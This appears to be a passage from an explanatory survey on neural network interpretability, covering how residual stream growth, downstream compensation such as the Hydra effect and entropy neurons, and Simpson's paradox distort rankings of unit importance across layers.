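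$$y = \frac{x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(x) = \frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{d}}$$

for a stream $x$ with $d$ entries. As with LayerNorm, the length of $x$ cancels, so the layer's computation depends almost entirely on the direction of the stream. The derivative is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\left(I - \frac{x x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\right)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The bracket removes any change along the stream itself, and the factor in front divides the rest by the stream's size. Backpropagation multiplies by this derivative, so the gradient with respect to a stream entry carries a factor of about 1/rms.

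Activations in the residual stream therefore grow with its norm, while gradients shrink in proportion. If the norm is 10 at layer 2 and 100 at layer 20, and the normalised inputs are equally important at both layers, then entries score ten times higher at layer 20 when measured by activation and ten times higher at layer 2 when measured by gradient. Both differences come from the choice of measure, and they cancel when the gradient is multiplied by the activation.

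Unlike an entry of the stream, an MLP neuron's activation doesn't grow with the stream, because the neuron computes it from the normalised stream. The neuron then writes this activation times a fixed output vector. If output vectors stay the same length while the stream grows tenfold, the gradient with respect to a neuron falls to about a tenth. This reflects a real drop in influence, because the neuron now changes the stream's direction less. If training makes the later output vectors ten times longer, the gradient doesn't fall. Dividing out the stream's norm would therefore give the right answer for stream entries but erase a real difference between neurons.

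A write of norm 1 from layer 2 is still in the residual stream at layer 20, but by then it is only 1 part in 100, the same as a write of norm 1 from layer 20. The final normalisation divides both writes by the same number, so their direct influence on the logits is the same size, other things being equal. The early write has more influence on the layers in between, because they receive it while the stream is still small.

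Some growth of the residual stream is unavoidable. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) argues that $L$ independent writes of norm 1 add up to a stream whose expected squared norm is $L$, so the next layer needs a write of norm about $\sqrt{L}$ to match everything before it, or about 10 after 100 writes. Under similar assumptions, *ResiDual* (2023) derives how much the normalised input changes from one layer to the next. By its formula, a typical entry changes by 0.52 after layer 4 and by 0.10 after layer 100. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for pre-norm transformers before training, where the variance of the stream grows in proportion to the number of layers while the variance of each block's output stays constant.

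Training can change this, because a layer can learn to write longer vectors. How much the norm grows varies between models, so a correction fitted to one can be wrong for another. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that over the layers it analysed, the norm grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that the norm varies little within a layer in seven models from four families. The factor of 1/rms is therefore nearly constant within a layer, so it hardly affects how the layer's units rank against each other, but it moves the whole layer up or down in a ranking that combines layers.

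The main exceptions are tokens with massive activations, which are single stream entries hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones, usually at the first token of a text. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tested the 1/rms factor on such tokens. They set the largest entries to zero one at a time and multiplied the gradient norm by the token's rms. The product should stay constant, and it stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. This supports the factor only weakly, because removing the massive activation changed the rms by only about 5%, so the product would have stayed nearly constant even if the gradient hadn't changed. The derivative above is a better reason to accept the factor.

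Their training experiments are more informative about scale. In a model with 51 million parameters, the typical activation size kept rising when they turned off weight decay near the peak. With weight decay on, it fell by 11% even at a constant learning rate. The peak size of the massive activations was roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the weight decay coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient would roughly halve it. The largest activation was at entry 207 with one random seed and entry 263 with another. A ranking of units by raw activation would therefore depend on the weight decay setting, and which unit ranked first would depend on the random seed.

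### Whether late layers do less

If writes shrink relative to the stream, late layers should also have less effect on what passes through them. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, put this in terms of Jacobians. In a residual network the Jacobian of a layer is the identity plus the derivative of the layer's write. Assuming independent, normally distributed activations and weights, they bound the amplification from the first layer to the last by

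$$\prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\left(1 + \frac{A}{\sigma_l} + \frac{B}{\sigma_l^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_l$ is the standard deviation of the stream's entries and $A$ and $B$ are constants. With $A = B = 1$, the factor for one layer is 1.11 when $\sigma_l$ is 10 and 1.01 when it is 100. A layer with a factor so close to 1 passes changes on almost as they came.

The same researchers removed one layer at a time from several language models without retraining them. In the pre-norm models, removing a layer beyond about the 18th often made little difference to accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In BERT-Large, an older post-norm model, which normalises after each addition to the stream, the late layers mattered more than the early ones. BERT differs from the others in many ways, so they also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in the placement of the normalisation, and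 found the same contrast. *Mix-LN* (2024) found a similar contrast in gradients, which at the start of training were larger in the early layers of a pre-norm model and in the late layers of a post-norm one. A gradient ranking may therefore favour early layers in one network and late layers in another because the normalisation is placed differently.

A sum can change direction slowly even if every new term is different, so the stream can be similar at neighboring layers even when each layer adds something new. Sun and colleagues also take this similarity as evidence of disuse, noting that the angle between the stream at neighboring layers, as a fraction of 180 degrees, is below 0.2 for nearly half the layers of Qwen3-8B. But if every layer writes a vector of norm 1 at right angles to all the previous ones, this fraction is already below 0.2 after two writes and about 0.07 after 18. Gahtan,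 Galil and Bronstein (2026) make the general point in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, using a measure of how many distinct states a stream goes through. With completely distinct writes of equal size, the measure equals $2L/(L+1)$ for $L$ layers, which is always less than 2. Fifteen of the sixteen models they measured were lower still, mostly because real writes are correlated, and they warn against reading this as unused depth.

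Interventions are better evidence. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped each layer of Llama 3.1 70B in turn on ten math problems. For each later layer $l$ they recorded how much its write changed when they skipped layer $s$:

$$C(s,l) = \frac{\|(h_{l+1}-h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1}-h_l\|}$$

Here $h_l$ is the stream in the normal run and $\bar h_l$ is the stream in the run with the layer skipped. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on what later layers wrote to the stream. But it changed the predicted probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer did, as one would expect if late layers mostly affect the logits directly. At tokens after the ones where the layer was skipped, skipping a layer in the second half had much less effect than skipping one in the first half. Late layers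 are therefore about as important as early ones for the current prediction, but less important for later predictions.

This seems to conflict with the finding that many late layers can be removed without much loss of accuracy on MMLU. The tasks, models and metrics all differ. Csordás and colleagues found that late layers mostly refine the probabilities of a prediction that is already forming, and MMLU accuracy would not reflect much of that refinement.

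*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (Muhtar, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether depth itself makes layers less useful by training models of the same width with 12 to 32 layers. It counted a layer as useful if replacing it with its best linear approximation raised the loss by more than 10%. The paper's text reports that the useful share falls from 0.75 at 12 layers to 0.53 at 32, but its table lists 12 useful layers out of 12 and 18 out of 32, or 1.00 and 0.56. The share falls either way, though in the table the number of useful layers rises. The test would count a layer that does important linear work as useless, so it measures something narrower than importance. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that existing models of different sizes effectively use a roughly constant share of their depth.

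The most controlled comparison of designs is *DepthBench*, a benchmark from September 2026. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained ten architectures with about 400 million parameters each, in shapes from 16 wide layers to 70 narrow ones. They tuned the learning rate for each architecture and kept the data and the rest of the training the same. Then they computed $C(s,l)$ for the 32-layer models and counted the pairs of layers that scored above 0.45. They left out pairs whose skipped layer was in the first quarter, because the first few layers are important in nearly every design. They also swapped pairs of layers and counted how often this changed the loss by more than 15%.

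| Design | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Late pairs with $C > 0.45$ | Late swaps that change the loss by over 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN (standard pre-norm) | 2.759 | 2.782 | about 1% | about 8% |
| HC | 2.729 | 2.699 | about 7% | about 35% |
| Full AttnRes | 2.751 | 2.718 | about 16% | about 46% |

Hyper-connections (HC) keep several residual streams and mix them with learned weights. Full AttnRes gives each layer a weighted average of all earlier outputs, so a late output isn't necessarily a small term in a growing sum. Influence between late layers evidently depends on how the network combines its layers' outputs, not only on depth.

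However, the score doesn't measure importance for the output. When Wang and colleagues removed single layers and tested the models on easy science questions, HC behaved much like the standard design. In both, removing the first layer hurt performance most, and removing most later layers hurt it only modestly. HC had about seven times as many strong interactions between late layers as the standard design, but removing one of those layers didn't hurt performance comparably more.

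The growth of the stream does not explain everything either. Sun and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$ to slow the growth, and they report lower training loss with it. But in DepthBench, models with this scaling still had very few strong interactions between late layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) even found that the scaling shifted the use of depth toward earlier layers in models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. This may be because a smaller input also reduces what the layer adds to the stream, so the layer's contribution may be no larger relative to the stream than before.

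### What a score normalisation should remove

Normalising the scores should remove differences that one can add or remove without changing what the network computes or the effect of removing a unit. The scale of a layer of ReLU units is one such difference. The overall scale of the residual stream in a pre-norm transformer is another, because doubling the embedding and every write to the stream leaves all the normalised inputs the same. The growth of the stream from layer to layer is not such a difference, because no rescaling can enlarge the stream at layer 20 alone without changing the relative sizes of the writes.

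Importance scores should preserve differences between layers in how much damage removing a unit does. These differences can arise because some layers' normal-sized changes are amplified more than others', because a layer is a bottleneck, because units are redundant, or because a neuron adds only a small amount to a large residual stream. Whether to correct for width depends on how the scores will be used, since splitting a unit into copies preserves the network's function but reduces the effect of deleting any one copy. Scores for pruning single units should include the effect of width. Comparisons of whole layers should measure the effect of removing the same share of units from each, because the effects of removing redundant units one at a time don't sum to the effect of removing them together.

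Importance scores can differ between layers because of the scale of the activations as well as real differences in influence. Suppose the scores in layer 2 are on average ten times those in layer 20, with a factor of 5 coming from activation scale and a factor of 2 from influence. A good normalisation would keep the factor of 2, but dividing each score by its layer's average removes both factors. Separating them requires interventions of comparable size in both layers, because the averages only give their combined effect.

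## Total effects, direct effects and compensation by later layers

Interventions of the same size in layer 2 and layer 20 can affect the rest of the network very differently. A change in layer 2 reaches the logits both directly, along the residual stream, and through every later layer that reads the stream. Ablation measures the combined effect of these routes. Separating the direct effect from the effect through later layers shows how much of the difference between two layers comes from their units and how much comes from the layers after them.

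### Three effects of one intervention

Let $M$ be the output metric in the intact run, $h$ the unit's activation, $r$ its replacement and $D$ the activations of everything downstream. In the intact run $D$ has the values $D_0$, and under ablation it has the values $D_r$. The definitions that McGrath and colleagues take from causal inference then amount to

$$\text{total} = M(\mathrm{do}(h=r)) - M$$

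$$\text{direct} = M(\mathrm{do}(h=r,\; D=D_0)) - M$$

$$\text{indirect} = M(\mathrm{do}(D=D_r)) - M$$

To measure a unit's total effect, we change the unit and let everything downstream respond. For the direct effect, we change the unit but hold everything downstream at its intact values. For the indirect effect, we keep the unit at its intact value and change only the downstream activations. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) instead computes the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect. For a logit, the two versions of the indirect effect agree if the scale of the final normalisation stays fixed, because the contributions to the logit then add up. For a probability or a loss, they may differ.

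Total effects require a separate run for each unit. Direct effects are much cheaper in a transformer. If a neuron writes its activation times an output vector $w$, and $u_t$ is the vector that reads the logit of token $t$ from the normalised stream, the direct effect on that logit is

$$\frac{(r-h)\, w\cdot u_t}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale of the final normalisation in the intact run. With $h=2$, $r=0$, $w\cdot u_t=20$ and $\sigma=10$, it is −4. One run supplies $h$ and $\sigma$ for every neuron in the network. The formula only applies at the token position where the model makes its prediction. A neuron at an earlier position has a direct effect of exactly zero, because its output has to pass through an attention layer to reach the later position.

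In this example, the neuron with the direct effect of −4 is neuron A, and it is in an early layer. The table shows how the logit changes when A's activation goes to zero.

| Contribution to the logit | Intact | A ablated, the rest fixed | A ablated, the rest recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A later MLP layer | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| A later attention head | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Everything else | 8 | 8 | 8 |
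| Logit | 10 | 6 | 9 |

The MLP layer was cancelling half of A's contribution and stops when that contribution is removed. The attention head also starts to contribute. Together these changes restore 3, which is the indirect effect. The direct effect is −4, so the total effect is −1.

Neuron B is also in an early layer. It contributes nothing directly to the logit, but later layers use its output, and ablating it lowers the logit by 3. Neuron C is in the last layer and contributes 2 directly. No attention or MLP layer comes after C, so ablating it lowers the logit by 2, apart from any change in the final normalisation. From largest to smallest, the order is A, C, B by direct effect and B, C, A by total effect.

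An early unit has more layers after it that can compensate for its removal. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) reports that erasing one component of the activations in merged models had almost no effect on the output at depths 3 to 8, but had an effect of 0.026 to 0.041 at depth 20 and 0.037 to 0.058 at depth 25, depending on the random seed. In a follow-up at depths 8 and 14, later layers rebuilt the component in nearly its original direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.99. A ranking by total effect would put this component near the bottom at depth 5 and much higher at depth 25.

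### The Hydra effect and self-repair

McGrath and colleagues made the first large measurement of such compensation in 2023, on a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family with 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named person plays. For each prompt they ablated one layer at a time at the last token, by resampling from 15 other prompts, and recorded the change in the logit of the model's first choice. (They first subtracted the average logit over the vocabulary.)

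For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also break later layers. Ablating attention layer 18, for example, made attention layer 20 contribute more than before. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the favoured token's logit, also lowered it by less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the fall in the logit, close to the 3 out of 4 in the example above. Compensation explained the most variance in the later layers' changes at layer 23, where it explained 92%. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, like neuron B, and the last few layers had only direct effects.

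Ranking this model's layers by total effect therefore understates the direct contributions of middle layers by more than half, but barely affects those of the last layers. These results come from ablating whole layers in one model on one kind of prompt, and single neurons may well behave differently.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's own direct effect. For neuron A, this is −1 − (−4) = 3. Many heads in later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied so much from token to token that no fixed discount per layer could correct for it. Sometimes later components restored more than the head had contributed, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

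Part of the repair came from the final LayerNorm. If its scale is $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so $S'$ is smaller than $S$ and every remaining contribution grows. With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of only 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Even a unit in the last layer is therefore subject to some compensation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they offer this as a rough indication. Zero ablation changed the scale most reliably: for one head in Pythia-160M it shortened the stream on every token they examined,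 against 91% of tokens for resampling.

Much of the rest came from a few neurons that had been counteracting the head. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of the 11,008 in the final MLP layer, restored 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. This neuron usually differed from case to case. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of tokens.

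### Cancelling and backup

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it has one: the "repairing" components were already opposing the ablated one, and ablation just removes what they oppose. They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the answer. Instead of deleting this core, they varied the strength $\lambda$ of its true-or-false signal, from 1 (intact) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much each later component $r$ supported the right answer:

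$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The contribution of a component that switches on when the core fails should stay flat and then jump, while that of a component that always responds in proportion to the core should follow a straight line. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the component opposed the core. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the right answer's margin by 2.1 in the intact model and raised it by 3.9 after a strong enough reversal of the core's signal.

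The share of counterweights may not hold for networks in general, because Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at one token and picked components that visibly promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The final normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far less than the 30% Rushing and Nanda reported. Much of this gap is probably due to the different interventions, since giving a neuron its value for the opposite statement does not necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream.

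The older idea of a dormant backup comes from the name task in GPT-2 small, where three heads copy the name and eight others can take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main heads changed the margin between the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

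These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In the formula above, a head with $\text{own}_r = 2$ and $\gamma_r = -2$ contributes 0 in the intact model and 2 once the signal is gone. It looks dormant in the intact model even though it is responding to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit respond linearly, and that all seven are counterweights. One could test whether the attention head in the table responds linearly or is a true backup by lowering A's activation by a tenth. A head with a linear response would contribute 0.1 more, while a true backup would not yet respond.

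### Whether the total effect is the importance

A unit's importance can be defined as its total effect. If removing unit A lowers the logit by 1, then A's importance is 1, regardless of A's direct effect. This is the right definition for deleting a single unit, because the later layers will compensate in the pruned network just as they did in the test.

On the other reading, the total effect understates what A did. A researcher who used it to explain how the intact network reached its answer would leave out a neuron that supplied 4 of the logit's 10 points. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component is irrelevant or important when later layers fully compensate for its removal, but they leave the question open.

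How far the second reading holds depends on the kind of compensation. The MLP layer in the table was already subtracting 2 because of A, so counting all 4 points as A's contribution overstates its net influence. If the attention head is a true backup, A's net contribution in the intact network was 2, and the total effect of 1 understates it. If the head responds linearly, the net contribution was 1, and the total effect is right. The evidence from Ahmad and colleagues therefore favours the total effect as a measure of net influence, at least in the task they studied, although the 4 points still describe what A wrote.

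A backup unit's total and direct effects are both zero while the main unit is working, so neither identifies it as a backup. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. They therefore ablate each candidate head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary ablation. However, the researcher has to know the main heads in advance, and many of the top-ranked heads were not documented backups.

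The same problem limits total effects as a guide to removing many units. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, another way of passing information between parts of an image. Removing one block lowered accuracy by 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points on average, depending on the size of the model. Removing all the blocks of one type lowered it by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. Scrambled changes of the same size compounded much less, so most of the extra damage came from losing what the blocks computed together.

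### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in the last layer have a small direct effect but a large total effect, even though no attention or MLP layer follows them. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these entropy neurons work. They are the "confidence neurons" that Baroni and colleagues studied in GPT-2. They have unusually large output weights but write almost entirely in directions that barely affect the logits directly. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions among the 768 dimensions of its residual stream. Writing in these directions increases the stream's norm, so the final LayerNorm divides everything else in the stream by a larger number.

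If an entropy neuron lengthens the stream by a quarter, a logit difference of 5 between two possible answers shrinks to 4. The same answer remains more likely, but its probability falls from 99.3% to 98.2%. This lowers the loss by about 1 when that confident prediction is wrong and raises it by about 0.01 when it is right.

Stolfo and colleagues set six entropy neurons and 100 random last-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small to their average values, one at a time, over 25,600 tokens. They measured the absolute change in loss twice, once normally and once with the LayerNorm scale held fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for the random neurons, but for some of the entropy neurons it reduced the effect to a small fraction of the total effect. Similar neurons appear in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. They seem to persist through further training, since *How Post-Training Reshapes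 LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in base models and in the versions trained to follow instructions.

A ranking by the usual direct effect therefore puts entropy neurons far too low, because it holds the LayerNorm scale fixed. Baroni and colleagues define the exact direct effect by subtracting a component's output from the final residual stream and applying LayerNorm again, which lets the scale change. By that definition, an entropy neuron's whole effect is direct. This takes little compute, because it only repeats the last step of the network for each neuron. Fixing the scale matters less for ordinary neurons. When *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared the fixed-scale shortcut with patching the direct path for three neurons in MLP layer 10 of GPT-2, the results differed only in magnitude.

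### Ranking by direct effect alone

Since later layers compensate unevenly, one could rank all units by direct effect, which excludes the later layers' response. Every unit at the final token would then have the same path to the logits, whatever its layer, and a single run would cover the whole network. The ranking would also account for the entire output, because every change in the logits ultimately comes through some component's direct effect.

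In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ranked components of Chinchilla 70B, an 80-layer model, by their direct effect on the correct letter in multiple-choice questions. Out of thousands of attention heads and MLP layers, 45 accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect. They then patched each of the 45 to measure its total effect, and the two measures agreed only somewhat. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. By contrast, head 18 in layer 24 had a large total effect, most of which came from influencing which letter later heads copied.

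That head was on the list because it also had a fairly high direct effect. Selecting components by direct effect can't show how many components with no direct effect have a large total effect, but two later experiments suggest that some do. Poonia and Jain gave Llama 3.2 1B prompts that differed in one word describing a student, such as "good" or "bad", and patched each layer's output from one prompt into the other. The first few MLP layers had among the largest total effects on the answer, but only MLP layers near the end had any direct effect. Patching the first MLP layer at only the changed word's position had nearly as much effect as patching it at every position. That position comes before the answer, so its direct effect is zero by construction. A ranking by direct effect would therefore put some of the most influential activations in the network last.

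*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) found that the direct effects of the MLP layers in CLIP, a model that matches images to text, barely vary from image to image, so replacing those effects with their averages changes almost nothing. The paper instead studied the neurons' effects through later attention layers.

Total effects are a better basis than direct effects for comparing units in layer 2 with units in layer 20, because a unit in layer 2 can affect the output entirely through the layers in between. Direct effects capture only the last step of the computation, so ranking by them is reasonable for finding the units that write the answer into the logits. Measuring them as well takes only one more run. A low total effect with a large direct effect points to compensation, and the researcher can check for backups by ablating the unit and then measuring the later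 units again.

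## When a ranking of all units contradicts the rankings within layers

Measuring units' total effects takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for properties of a unit's activity that predict its importance. For image classifiers, an obvious candidate is class selectivity, which is how much more strongly a unit responds to one class of image than to the others. Two research groups tested it by ablation and reached opposite conclusions, partly because one group's main result came from ranking all of a network's units together, while the other also ranked the units within each layer separately.

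### Selectivity and ablation effects

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, give the full account of the experiments behind the "cat neurons" result. They measured selectivity by

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5.

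Morcos and colleagues studied a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero, recorded the change in test loss, and compared the ranking by selectivity with the ranking by damage. Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network. Selective units also mattered no more than others in the ImageNet network. Mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activity reveals about the class, was also a poor predictor of damage. They concluded that highly selective units may even be harmful.

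Selectivity also increased with depth in both convolutional networks, and ablation did more damage in early layers than in late ones in all three networks. Together, these trends would make selectivity and importance negatively correlated across all units even if the two were unrelated within each layer.

### Three information measures

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, repeated the comparison on fully connected networks. They used five architectures:

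| Data | Units in the hidden layers | Networks per setting |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100, 100 | 50 |
| FashionMNIST (items of clothing) | 100, 100 | 50 |
| FashionMNIST | 20, 20 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250, 500, 250, 500 | 35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1000, 750, 500, 250 | 35 |

They trained each architecture with ReLU units and with sigmoid units, whose activations lie between 0 and 1. They also varied the regularisation, using none, weight decay, Dropout (which switches off random units during training), or Dropout with batch normalisation. The 35 or 50 networks in each setting differed only in their random starting weights.

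For each unit they recorded only whether it was on or off, which for a ReLU unit means active or not. With $T$ for this state and $Y$ for the class of the image, the three measures are

$$H(T) = -\sum_t P(t)\log P(t), \qquad I(T;Y) = H(T) - H(T\,|\,Y), \qquad \max_y D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(P_{T|Y=y}\,\|\,P_T\right)$$

Entropy, the first, measures how much the unit's state varies. Mutual information measures how much of this variation is related to the class. The third, KL selectivity, measures how far the unit's behaviour on one class departs from its usual behaviour. With ten equally common classes, they have the following values in bits:

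| The unit is active on | Entropy | Mutual information | KL selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of the images in each class | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All images of five classes, no others | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All images of one class, no others | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3.32 |

For ReLU units, all three measures pass the rescaling test, because multiplying a unit's activations by 10 doesn't change when it is active. The selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues also passes, because the factor of 10 cancels. Differences in activation scale between layers therefore can't cause the contradiction between the rankings.

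### Cumulative ablation

Because redundancy can hide the effect of removing a single unit, Amjad and colleagues used cumulative ablation. They ranked the units by one of the measures, set the lowest-ranked units to zero, and tracked accuracy as they removed more units. If a low score means low importance, accuracy should fall more slowly than when units are removed in random order. Removing the highest-ranked units first should lower accuracy faster than random removal does.

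Ranking all units together gave poor results. In the digit networks trained with ReLU units and Dropout, removing the 101 units with the lowest entropy left accuracy 51.2 percentage points lower than removing 101 random units. Removing units with low mutual information also did far more harm than random removal. With weight decay instead of Dropout, the entropy ranking was no better or worse than random removal.

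In the Dropout networks, most first-layer units had less mutual information than any second-layer unit, so the bottom of the ranking consisted almost entirely of first-layer units. The first layer has only 100 units, and once they are all removed, no information about the image reaches the output, whereas random removal leaves about half of each layer. The large drop in accuracy when units were removed by mutual information therefore shows that the score separates the two layers, but it is little evidence of how important any single unit is.

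Ranking the units of one layer at a time gave the opposite result. The table shows the accuracy after removing 80 of the 100 first-layer units, in percentage points relative to removing 80 at random.

| Networks | Score | Lowest scores removed | Highest scores removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ReLU, Dropout | Mutual information | +21.9 | −47.4 |
| Clothing, ReLU, weight decay | KL selectivity | +15.2 | −30.7 |
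| Digits, sigmoid, weight decay | Mutual information | +10 | −11 |

In the sigmoid networks, removing a unit meant setting it to its average instead of zero. In the second layer of the digit networks, the order of removal made little difference, and removing the 50 lowest-ranked units had a negligible effect. Removing 80 random units from the first layer reduced performance by 28.9 points more than removing 80 from the second.

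In the CIFAR-10 networks, the measures were generally good indicators of a unit's importance in the second to fourth layers. In the third layer of the first CIFAR-10 architecture, only about 70 of the 250 units had positive scores. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify, while removing all the others made almost no difference.

### Simpson's paradox

Amjad and colleagues call the contradiction an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every subgroup reverses in the combined data. According to *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021), Blyth named the paradox after Edward Simpson in a 1972 paper. In an example by Judea Pearl, quoted in *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021), a drug seems to harm both men and women but to benefit the whole population. This can happen if most people who take the drug are of the sex that recovers more often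 anyway.

A network with two units in each of two layers can show the same reversal:

| Unit | Layer | Score | Rise in loss when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

Within each layer, the unit with the higher score has the larger effect. But every unit in layer 2 has a higher score and a smaller effect than every unit in layer 1, so Spearman's correlation over all four units is −0.6.

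In this example, a unit's effect is 10 times its score plus 4 in layer 1, and 10 times its score minus 7 in layer 2. More generally, suppose that a unit with score $s$ in layer $l$ has effect $f_l(s)$. The score ranks units correctly within each layer if every $f_l$ is increasing, but a correct ranking across layers is guaranteed only if $f_l$ is also the same function in every layer.

Conversely, a rank correlation over the whole network is weak evidence about single layers. In a network with 20 equally wide layers, about 95% of all pairs of units are in different layers, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between layers.

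Suppose we want to prune two units from this network, and the effects of removing them add up. Removing the two units with the lowest scores overall, A and B, raises the loss by 11. Removing the lowest-scoring unit in each layer, A and C, raises it by 6. The best choice, C and D, raises it by 3. Amjad and colleagues recommend pruning layer by layer when using their measures. This avoids the worst choice here, but a ranking within layers doesn't show how many units to remove from each layer. Rescaling the scores in each layer could fix this, but only if it makes the relation between score and effect the same in every layer.

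### What the paradox does not explain

Simpson's paradox does not fully reconcile the two studies. If it did, Morcos and colleagues would have found positive correlations within layers. When they computed the correlation separately for each layer of the CIFAR-10 network, most of the negative correlation came from within the early layers, and selectivity was unrelated to importance in the later ones.

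Batch normalisation may be part of the reason. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found no clear relation between their measures and importance in networks trained with batch normalisation and Dropout. In the first layer of the digit networks trained this way, removing the 80 units with the lowest KL selectivity was no better than removing 80 at random. The studies also differ in the type of network, in the output metric, and in whether they removed units singly or cumulatively. Neither group tested these differences one at a time.

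Amjad and colleagues limit their conclusions to fully connected networks, and their results with sigmoid units were weak and inconsistent. Some ReLU networks were exceptions too. In the small clothing networks trained with Dropout, removing first-layer units with *low* KL selectivity did more harm than removing units at random. In the second CIFAR-10 architecture with weight decay, more than half of the second-layer units had zero entropy, but removing them lowered accuracy. These units were apparently always active, and the size of their activation mattered, which an on-or-off measure can't detect.

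The value that replaces a unit's output may also affect the layers differently. Morcos and colleagues found that ablation to the mean did more damage than ablation to zero. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, an earlier version of their study, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) could not reproduce this in general. On digits and clothing, ablation to the mean sometimes did less damage in the first layer, while ablation to zero usually did less in the second. Switching between the mean and zero could therefore change how the two layers compare.

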